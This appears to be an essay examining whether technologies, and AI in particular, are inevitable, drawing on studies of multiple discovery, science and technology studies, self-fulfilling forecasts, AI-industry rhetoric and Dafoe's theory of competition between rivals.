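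The last of these is weak evidence, since people can be willing to predict and still be wrong. The absence of leaps is better evidence, and Heilbroner explained it well. Inventors are limited by what people know and by what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large iron cylinders of accurate dimensions. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder. Many industries also have to change together before a new machine is worth having, which takes capital that societies accumulate slowly. This shows that technologies have prerequisites, but not that people will invent something soon after the prerequisites are in place.

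In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, photography and the theory of natural selection. They reasoned that an invention needs able people and a stock of existing ideas and tools to combine. Able people are born at about the same rate in every generation, so the timing of an invention must depend on the stock. By this reasoning, once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

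The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that "multiples", discoveries that two or more people make independently, are the normal case. He thought "singletons", which only one person makes, need special explanation. Many scientists drop a project when they learn that somebody else has published the result, so several people may have been close to a discovery that looks like a singleton. Others leave discoveries unpublished in their notebooks, as the chemist Henry Cavendish did. Scientists also rush to publish and quarrel over who was first, which would make little sense if they didn't expect rivals.

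These are good reasons to think that lists of multiples are too short. But Merton came close to treating every discovery as support, because he counted singletons as hidden multiples. An abandoned project is evidence when a historian finds one, but it isn't safe to assume that there was one behind every singleton.

Merton also gave individuals a larger role than Ogburn and Thomas did. By his count, the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples. Others made the same discoveries, but it took many people to match what Kelvin did alone. If he had died young, physics would probably have reached the same results more slowly.

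Barnett and colleagues add cases from engineering. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month. The patent office received filings on the telephone from both Bell and Gray on the same day, and logged Bell's fifth and Gray's thirty-ninth.

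Their other evidence is that isolated societies developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

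### Counting apples

Even if people make many discoveries more than once, they could still miss many others. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree, representing possible discoveries, and 1,000 blindfolded pickers who each grasp one apple at random. Some pickers grasp the same apple, so other apples are left unpicked.

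The number of hands on each apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often rare independent events coincide. If μ is the average number of finders per discovery, the share of discoveries with exactly k finders is

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, about 37 percent of possible discoveries (1/e) have no finder, another 37 percent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 percent have two or more. About 42 percent of the discoveries that somebody makes are therefore multiples, even though more than a third of all possible discoveries go unmade. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the ten reluctant firms.

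Price compared the model with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber had studied closely. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later assembled a list of 579, which he analyzed in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). A model with an average of about 0.8 finders per discovery fitted Simonton's list best. The table compares each list with a model scaled to give the same total number of multiples.

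| People who made the discovery | Model, average of 1 | Merton and Barber's list | Model, average of 0.8 | Simonton's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown | 1,361 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted | 1,089 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 | 435 | 449 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | 116 | 104 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The fit is fairly good for a model with one adjustable number, except for the eleven discoveries on Merton and Barber's list that had six or more finders. With an average of 0.8 finders per possible discovery, the model implies that about 45 percent are never made. Simonton concluded that chance can explain the pattern of multiples, so there is no need to assume that the times made each discovery inevitable.

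The top rows of the table are inferences, however. Nobody can count discoveries that people failed to make, so the figure for them depends on the assumption that every discovery is equally easy to make. If half of all discoveries attracted 0.2 finders on average and the other half 1.8, the overall average would still be 1 and multiples would still be common, at 28 percent, but 49 percent of discoveries would go unmade. Merton's point about abandoned projects suggests a smaller unmade share. If many would-be finders stopped when they heard that somebody had beaten them, the true average is higher than the lists suggest, and fewer discoveries go unmade. The model can't establish the real share, but it does show that multiples can be common even when a great many discoveries go unmade.

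The 37 percent of apples left untouched in Price's model are those missed when each picker reaches up once. If another 1,000 pickers came along in the next generation, the untouched share would fall to about 14 percent, and after a third generation to about 5 percent. So the model casts doubt on the claim that inventions arrive promptly, but supports the weaker claim that people who keep looking will eventually find nearly everything. That is close to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. Some inventions may still never be made because they become obsolete first. If nobody thought of a better way to rig a merchant ship before steam took over, the world may never have it, though its absence will matter little.

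### The same invention, found separately

A list of multiples also depends on judging correctly that two people found the same thing. In a 1959 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve scientists who each found parts of what we now call the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. Kuhn found that hardly any two of them said the same thing at the time. They look like joint discoverers because later physicists combined their results.

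Inventions raise the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues call Gray's telephone almost identical to Bell's. Gray described a transmitter in which the voice moves a rod in a liquid and so varies an electric current. Bell's patent application mostly concerned a different transmitter, based on an electromagnet, and mentioned the liquid method as an alternative. The two men made the same invention if it is described as "sending speech by wire", but they overlapped only in part if it is described as a particular device. Broader descriptions produce more multiples, but each one is weaker evidence about what anybody would have built.

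Heilbroner cited the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explode and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner used these clusters as evidence that invention follows a sequence, since unrelated ideas would not appear in such groups. They are also evidence against a single path. People who wanted to fly found many ways to do it, which suggests that people's needs are easier to predict than the devices that will meet them.

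The word "simultaneous" is also used loosely. Only about a fifth of the multiples that Merton and Barber examined fell within a single year, and in about a third of them ten years or more separated the discoveries. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The rediscovery suggests that somebody would have found the laws without Mendel, but a gap of 34 years fits poorly with the idea that discoveries come when the time is ripe.

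Discoveries also have to be independent to count as evidence of a fixed path. Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930, so the idea was in print for several years before von Ohain ran his. Zenas Wilber, the examiner who handled Bell's application, later swore that he had shown Bell Gray's filing, although Bell denied it and Wilber had earlier sworn otherwise. Even inventors who never meet may share teachers, suppliers and gossip. In *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (2020), Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds studied disputes between 1998 and 2014 in which separate parties claimed the same invention at the US patent office at nearly the same time. These rivals were 1.4 to 4 times more likely to live in the same area than comparable pairs of inventors. A multiple may therefore be evidence that one community was working on a problem, and weaker evidence of what would have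 been invented without that community.

Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) collects multiples by searching for papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side for the same result. The sample is larger and less hand-picked than Ogburn and Thomas's, but it still includes only discoveries that somebody made.

### Late, lost and absent inventions

The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons went on cutting into conscious patients for more than forty years. Then, between 1842 and 1846, the Americans Crawford Long, Horace Wells and William Morton all began using ether or nitrous oxide to prevent pain. A count of simultaneous inventions would include this case as evidence that inventions come when they are ready, even though nitrous oxide had been available for decades and ether for centuries. When several people find something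 at once, something has probably changed, but it could be what people think is worth doing rather than the technology.

Textiles offer an even plainer case of delay. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let a weaver send the thread across a wide loom by pulling a cord. It consisted mainly of wood and cord, which weavers had always had. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate that enough computing power had become available only about two years earlier. One can collect examples of short delays or long ones, so a fair test would need a sample chosen without knowing how long the delays were.

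Drago also uses the wheel as an example, which Barnett and colleagues list among the technologies that separate civilizations developed. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, but the Spanish found no carts or potter's wheels there, even though the Maya had built a road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that a person can push a wheelbarrow. Evidence from Europe partly supports him, since people there had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages.

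The resemblances between the Aztecs and the Spanish also need careful interpretation. Zero reached Europe from India by way of the Islamic world, so Europeans did not invent it. Writing did arise independently in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, but more than two thousand years apart. This is good evidence that settled, populous societies tend to find ways of keeping records, but very poor evidence about when they will do so.

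Drago also cites inventions that people made and then lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for even longer. A determinist can answer that complex gearing did come back and that modern builders have concrete. Drago objects that, given enough time, this answer works for anything, which makes the theory unfalsifiable. The objection is fair as far as timing goes, since no given date can disprove a prediction that something will eventually be invented.

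Barnett and colleagues also accept that each civilization worked within local constraints. If "the same problem" includes every local circumstance, no difference between societies could count as evidence against their claim.

Some possible technologies are hard to see because people stopped exploring them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suggests that opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of reactor too expensive to pursue, so engineers explored far fewer designs than they might have. Even if those designs had little commercial potential, Nielsen argues that such potential depends partly on public sentiment and is not a fixed property of the technology.

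### Order, timing and form

The strongest evidence for a fixed path concerns the order of inventions. Some technologies require others, so nobody could have built a nuclear reactor in 1700. But such requirements still allow many different orders. If ten inventions form two chains of five, and each invention needs only the one before it in its own chain, the ten could arrive in 252 different orders. Drago grants that nobody could have invented the internet before the Industrial Revolution, but points out that nothing forces tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defense. Heilbroner similarly conceded that knowledge advances in a similar sequence across cultures only in broad outline.

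The record supports much weaker claims about timing. Multiples show that the absence of one inventor usually delays an invention rather than preventing it, but the delay can be a month or a generation. Heilbroner noted that engineers in France, and then independently in England, developed a system of interchangeable parts that was not widely adopted in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labor was expensive and there were no guild traditions to overcome.

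The evidence on the form inventions take is mixed. Hall and Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium, probably because chemistry offered few cheap alternatives. Where physics allows many solutions, as with flight, inventors find many. The broad capability is easier to predict than the device, and the choice among possible devices depends as much on society as on engineering.

### What carries over to AI

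AI development seems to produce multiples, in which separate groups make the same advance at about the same time. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025. This looks like strong evidence that if one laboratory held back, another would do the same work within months.

The arrival of R1 after o1 is weaker evidence for a fixed path than it looks, because DeepSeek already knew that the approach could work. Learning this is a large part of discovery, since a firm can then spend heavily without fearing that the money will be wasted. The gap between o1 and R1 measures how fast a competent rival can follow, not how long the world would have waited if nobody had gone first. The design that the leading language models share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because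 laboratories that read the same papers and hire one another's staff will tend to build similar systems, whether or not a very different design would have worked as well.

Drago argues that choices brought AI forward by decades. Google published the research behind the transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models are based on, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return, and Drago says most people inside the company did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. These are plausible examples of decisions that mattered, but Drago's figure for their effect is less convincing. He notes that experts' estimates of the time left until general intelligence have shrunk tenfold since 2020, but they could have shrunk because events sped up or because the earlier estimates were wrong.

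Price's model also fits AI poorly. It assumes many pickers, each with a small and independent chance of reaching a given apple. At the frontier of AI, a few firms spend billions of dollars, and each has a large chance of building whatever the others build. Suppose there are five, each with an 80 percent chance of building a certain system. The chance that all five fail is about 3 in 10,000. If one firm withdraws, the chance that the other four fail is 16 in 10,000, so its withdrawal barely changes the chance that the system gets built.

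That calculation treats the failures as independent, which they would not be, because the firms depend on overlapping investors, governments and suppliers. If there were a 10 percent chance of something that stopped all five at once, such as a financial crash or an enforced agreement, the chance of nobody building the system would be about 10 percent, not 0.03 percent. Lists of multiples show what happens when one inventor drops out, but not what happens when every inventor loses the means or the permission to continue, so even the best cases of simultaneous invention support only conditional inevitability.

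AI also depends on at least one technology that others have not managed to duplicate. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Several people in chip manufacturing told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guesses that catching up could take well over a decade. People confidently gave him different explanations for this, so it is hard to say how long the monopoly will last. While it does, a government that wants to delay advanced AI has only a few firms and suppliers to deal with, whereas delaying the telephone in 1876 would have meant watching every workshop with a battery and a coil of wire.

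## How societies shape technology, and how talk of inevitability works

A government can use a bottleneck like ASML's only if it thinks delay is possible, and many people in politics and industry are sure that it isn't. Science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social groups, institutions and interests shape science and technology, developed partly in opposition to that view. Some STS scholars reconstruct how particular technologies came about to show that those technologies could have turned out differently. Others study claims of inevitability, because people who are told that something is bound to happen may help bring it about.

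### Bicycles and machine tools

In the 1870s the most admired bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a front wheel that could be five feet across. Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that it now looks like a clumsy step toward the modern bicycle only because we know what came next. Their approach, the social construction of technology, starts by identifying the groups a device mattered to, the problems each group saw in it and the solutions each would accept.

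Most people who rode the high-wheeler were young men with money and nerve, who used it for sport. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, they saw it as a "macho machine", while women and older men saw it as dangerous. Convention confined women to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people hated bicycles and threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels. Some of these people saw the high front wheel as a defect and others saw it as an attraction, so there was no single standard by which the high-wheeler was a poor bicycle.

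The air-filled tire shows how such disagreements end. John Dunlop, who patented it in 1888, meant it to reduce vibration. Sport cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people thought the tire ugly and impractical. It won them over because it was faster, according to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes. STS scholars call this "closure", when the groups stop arguing and accept one design as the standard form of the technology. By about 1898 cyclists took the diamond frame and air tires for granted and had begun to see the alternatives as mistakes.

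Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* summarizes the general claim that technical facts leave room for several workable designs, so a different one could have won. The bicycle's history only partly supports this. People with very different purposes have kept the same basic design for more than a century, which suggests that it has advantages that don't depend much on who is judging.

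The historian David Noble made a more political version of the argument in *Forces of Production* (1984), about the machine tools that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate these tools. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine could then repeat them. In numerical control, programmers in an office turned the drawing of a part into numerical instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took power away from machinists, who could otherwise set the pace of work or stop it. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) quotes an engineer who had worked on both systems as saying that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", while with numerical control it passes to management.

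Noble concluded that capitalists want domination more than profit. MacKenzie disagrees, because a firm that sacrificed profit for control would shrink unless something protected it. American machine-tool makers did later lose ground to Japanese firms that cared less about control, and MacKenzie suggests that military funding had sheltered the American firms until then. MacKenzie thinks nobody could calculate which system would be cheaper in the long run, so engineers fell back on a habit of distrusting hourly workers. One engineer told a researcher in the 1960s that he would mechanize even if the figures slightly favored labor. The choice also had a technical reason, since the Air Force wanted curved aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand. Noble's case is good evidence that relations between managers and workers influenced the design, but it doesn't show how much, and either system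 would have automated the work.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes's theory of technological momentum falls between determinism and social construction. People can shape a technological system fairly easily when it is young. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers and investors that depend on it, and it comes to influence society more than society influences it.

Hughes's best-known early example was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. Their process supplied fertilizer and then, during the war, explosives. Afterward the company had expensive plants and specialists in high-pressure chemistry, who looked for other uses for their skills and turned to making methanol, then gasoline from coal. Synthetic gasoline could not compete with cheap oil, and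 in December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for the gasoline. Although the engineers had not set out to serve a dictatorship, each step made the next more attractive.

MacKenzie argues that an established technological path can have momentum, "but never momentum of its own", although economists sometimes write as if a technology on such a path carries itself forward. In Hughes's example, the momentum consisted of plants already paid for, careers people wanted to continue and, eventually, a government contract. People could have abandoned any of these, though doing so became harder over time. Langdon Winner concluded that societies have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. That is also when they know least about its effects, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described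 in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Momentum therefore gives some support to the claim that AI is now very hard to stop, but not to the claim that it always was. The companies that built the momentum also can't cite it as an outside force that left them no choice.

### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, contrary to the common view that they cannot be. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designing bombs requires such knowledge, the ability to design them survives only as long as experienced designers train new ones. If design stopped for a generation, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent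 part of it.

The early history of the bomb partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the bomb, because the job would be too easy. The physicists expected that making the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed decades later still stressed that they relied on judgment as well as theory and test results.

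Having documents was also not enough to build a weapon quickly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, but its engineers spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the delay is weaker evidence than it seems. A better example is Fogbank, a classified material that American engineers had to remake in the 2000s for an old warhead. The plant had closed, few records remained and most of the experts had left, so relearning how to make it took years.

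An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to test whether they could design a credible one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had done so, with basic technical support from the laboratory. They did not have to build the bomb, which requires much of the tacit knowledge, but they showed that a few capable people could recover the principles fairly quickly. Anybody reinventing the bomb would also know from the start that it works, like DeepSeek after o1.

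Uninvention therefore means making a technology slower and more expensive to recover, and it lasts only while people maintain it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) applies the idea to all the materials, skills and institutions that support nuclear weapons. A state that dismantled all of these would need longer to rebuild than one that only retired its designers. Existing AI models would be harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons, because a trained model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy, even if the experts are gone. Preventing the training of better models would be easier, because training takes skilled people and enormous numbers of advanced chips, and governments can keep track of large factories and data centers.

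### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Robert Merton, who studied multiple discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. A classic example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Moore's Law is the standard example in technology. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to doubling every two years. The industry stayed close to that pace for decades, and many people came to treat it as something like a law of nature.

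MacKenzie argues that Moore's law lasted partly because people believed in it. A chip company depends on other firms for its materials, machines and design software. If it moves faster than they do, it lacks the tools to make its new chip, and if it moves more slowly, its customers buy from competitors. With a shared forecast, all these firms know when to be ready. From the 1990s the industry published formal roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need, so that suppliers could start work years in advance.

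MacKenzie shows the same reasoning on a smaller scale in supercomputers. In the 1980s designers expected machines to become ten times faster about every five years. The designer of the ETA-10 therefore decided that it had to be ten times faster than its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it about four times faster, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once. The forecast also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because that would have raised the cost and the risk of failure, and everyone agreed that a factor of ten was enough.

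This took a great deal of work as well as belief. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Shared forecasts also don't always come true. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but speeds stopped rising because supersonic flight was expensive and noisy.

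A simple model shows when a forecast can fulfill itself. Suppose that ten companies are considering a technology that will succeed only if at least six of them invest, and that each will invest only if it expects success. If they all expect success, they will all invest and the technology will succeed, but if they all expect failure, none will invest and it will fail. Either forecast would come true if the companies believed it, so its accuracy would not show that the outcome had been settled beforehand. But if each company would profit from investing whatever the others did, belief would make no difference. AI probably combines the two cases. Companies would keep selling useful AI products even if nobody expected superintelligence, but they would have much less reason to build data centers that pay off only if models keep improving quickly.

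A forecast can also come true because it discourages opponents. MacKenzie describes people who thought more accurate nuclear missiles were dangerous because accuracy might tempt a government to strike first. Many did not resist because they assumed arms control could not stop missiles from becoming more accurate, and their silence helped the improvement continue. Other forecasts lead people to prevent what was predicted. Engineers who expect a computer system to be dangerous add backups and safeguards, and MacKenzie thinks this is probably why such systems had killed relatively few people by the 1990s.

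Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. They are political scientists, and their study is a history and analysis of ideas, with no new data on how companies decide to invest. They divide commentators into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it likely. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree mainly over three questions that technical expertise can't settle:

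- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and how we would recognize it;
- how far into the future anyone can sensibly predict;
- whether technology will go on improving exponentially.

Fisher and Severini give good reasons to distrust long extrapolations on both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that the curve of progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a leading skeptic, thought internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but by the time of Fisher and Severini's writing it had reached about 92 percent in the United States. But they demand too much of the transformationalists when they say that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe in continued exponential progress and in a historical process that stays much the same over the long term. Someone who expects AGI within five years needs only to think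 that current methods, or modest improvements on them, will keep working that long. The speed-up in progress that Amodei reported in 2026 has made that easier to believe.

Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. People who are convinced that AGI is coming have a strong reason to get there first, so they hurry. The claim is plausible and fits the model of the ten companies, but Fisher and Severini don't test it.

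### The genie in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages from the hearings into themes and found that three beliefs came up repeatedly among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are defending American values.

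William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world instantly. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

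Leach concludes that industry framed the issue and senators accepted the framing. The quotations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally, though both may have absorbed it from elsewhere. Leach also writes that neither Blumenthal nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman asked at the first hearing for an agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system of their own. Blumenthal apparently thought a pause was unrealistic and rules were urgent. Leach worked alone, and the study gives representative passages instead of counts, so it doesn't show how often witnesses challenged these beliefs.

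Leach observes that industry representatives described AI as unstoppable, but also as so delicate that heavy regulation would hold it back. They can reconcile these claims by saying that somebody will build AI in any case, but that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. This makes AI only conditionally inevitable, so it is an argument against one country slowing down alone, but not against countries agreeing to slow down together.

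In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays from the fall of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds four shared techniques. Each writer denies being a prophet, then makes sweeping prophecies. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history. Each admits risks but doesn't let them change his optimistic conclusion. Each describes a future that seems to need his company, without presenting it as a business with competitors and investors. Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would be unlikely to share all four techniques unless their position in the industry pushed them toward it.

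Barkett's evidence is strongest for Altman, who presents the "Intelligence Age" as simply the next after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, though Altman also says that "human will" helps pave the way. The evidence is weaker for Amodei. The passage Barkett quotes about where humanity was "already headed" refers to democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei calls this a statistical tendency, "if not inevitably". Barkett's categories are also hard to avoid, because an executive who ignores risks counts as leaving out alternatives, while one who discusses them may count as absorbing criticism. Barkett proposes checking whether the discussion of risk narrows the claims that follow it, but readers could disagree about the result. The study covers only two essays and no contrasting company, so it can suggest, but not establish, that the industry produces this kind of writing.

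Governments use similar language. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach also described a kind of lock-in, in which governments need returns on what they have invested and need to keep the promises they have made. This resembles the momentum Hughes described, except that it begins with what governments say about AI.

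### Does hearing it change minds?

None of these studies measures how talk of inevitability affects the people who hear it. Barkett says so and leaves the question to future research. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI is inevitable, to read that it depends on what governments decide, or to read nothing on the subject, and then ask them all whether they support particular regulations.

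In a similar experiment, reported in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect, and others that it was very likely but not certain. Compared with people who had heard nothing about its chances, the first group viewed the limit more favorably and the second group viewed it less favorably. People seem to accept a restriction when it is certain but resist it when they might still avoid it. If the same holds for AI, calling it "inevitable" could weaken opposition, while calling it "very likely" could strengthen it.

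That is a guess, since a speed limit is a much smaller matter than AI. The experiment also measured how people felt about the restriction itself, not whether they wanted rules to govern it. People who accept that AI is coming may want stricter regulation for that reason, as Blumenthal seems to have done. Accepting it could affect support for a pause differently from support for safety testing, so a good survey would ask about each.

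### Where the critics overreach

Winner, who had no sympathy for determinism, attacked the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He complained that they explained in detail how a design came about but showed little interest in what it then did to people, and that they tended to overlook groups who had no say in it. Winner had earlier written about a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed and that suited large farms. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organization representing farmworkers sued over the university's use of public money. An account of how engineers and growers negotiated the design could be accurate and still leave out what mattered most, its effect on farmworkers. Winner also objected that constructivists seldom said whether a choice had been good or bad. Anyone asking whether there is a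 duty to build a technology needs to know both what it will do to people and whether that would be worth it.

A second problem is that choosing a technology's design is different from choosing whether to have it. Victorian cyclists settled what kind of bicycle people would ride, but nobody could decide that there would be no bicycles. The managers in Noble's study chose between two ways of automating a machine tool. The way STS scholars pick their cases makes this problem worse. MacKenzie notes that nearly all the major studies deal with controversies or situations where people could see alternatives. Such cases are bound to contain choices, just as a list of multiple discoveries is bound to contain discoveries made more than once. Uninvention is the main STS case that bears on whether a technology exists at all, and it supports only the claim that a technology can be delayed and made more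 difficult to develop.

Choices about the form a technology takes can still matter a great deal, as Cohen argued about socialism. If one way of building AI makes it controllable and another doesn't, choosing between them could matter more than whether AI arrives a few years earlier or later.

As with the Mechanize essay, a claim can be justificatory in Wyatt's sense and still be true. Nvidia makes money when people build AI, but Dally was still right that algorithms are public. His argument was weaker when he extended it from algorithms to AI as a whole, because the chips that train the most advanced models can't be sent anywhere at the press of a button. That criticism would hold even if Dally had no financial interest. Barkett likewise says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. An interest is a reason to give someone's unsupported claims less weight, and that applies equally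 to critics who have built careers on opposing the industry.

Unlike most forecasters, the chief executive of an AI company helps to decide the outcome, as Nixon does in Beardsley's example. An executive who says only that AI is coming is therefore partly announcing the company's own plans. Outsiders can check the more specific claim that competitors would carry on if the company stopped.

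## Competition between rivals and the record of restraint

Competitors often do carry on, and in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory of technology built around that fact. He later went to Google DeepMind to work on the safety and governance of its most capable models. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said the theory grew out of a disagreement with his teachers at Cornell. He had started his doctorate there, in a department known for social constructivism, hoping to explain patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, such as the steadiness of Moore's law. His teachers told him that technological determinism was a straw man.

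Dafoe thinks that constructivists and determinists are looking at different scales. Scholars who follow a design from meeting to meeting see people with ideas and interests, and conclude that those people decided the outcome. Scholars who compare whole societies over centuries see regularities that no individual seems to affect. Dafoe compares them to somebody who notices that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. Experts on wind and ripples might scoff, since they know of no way for the Moon to pull on water, but the pattern would still need explaining. Dafoe explains the historical patterns by competition:

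1. When a new technology appears, each group can adopt it, ignore it or restrict it.
2. Every group needs resources and security to keep up its way of life, and has rivals for both.
3. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals come under pressure.
4. The rivals either adopt the technology too or lose resources to groups that have.
5. So in the long run most of the surviving groups use it, although each could have refused.

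Historians who oppose determinism like to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Even a small advantage can decide a rivalry if it lasts. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and the one that adopts a technology then grows 2 percent a year while the other grows 1 percent. After ten years the adopter is about 10 percent richer, a gap that a determined government could ignore. After a century it is 2.7 times as rich and can buy or conquer much of what it wants. Determinism can therefore describe several centuries of world history well even if it predicts one country's next decade poorly.

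Governments can feel this pressure without losing a war, because they can imagine a defeat and modernize to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. This makes the theory harder to test, because a country that buys a weapon out of ambition looks much like one that buys it out of fear. Dafoe concedes that a critic could attribute the same behavior to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

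Dafoe's main example is Japan's attempt to do without guns. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, the government brought the gunsmiths together in one place and, by his account, paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade, and said he would return with more. Within fifteen years a revolution had overthrown the shogunate, and Japan began copying Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe overstates how far the Japanese forgot guns, since gunsmiths never stopped entirely and many villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops. But Japan did fall far behind in military technology, and it could do so safely because it was an island with no strong enemy nearby. Competition overturned the policy about eight generations after the shoguns adopted it.

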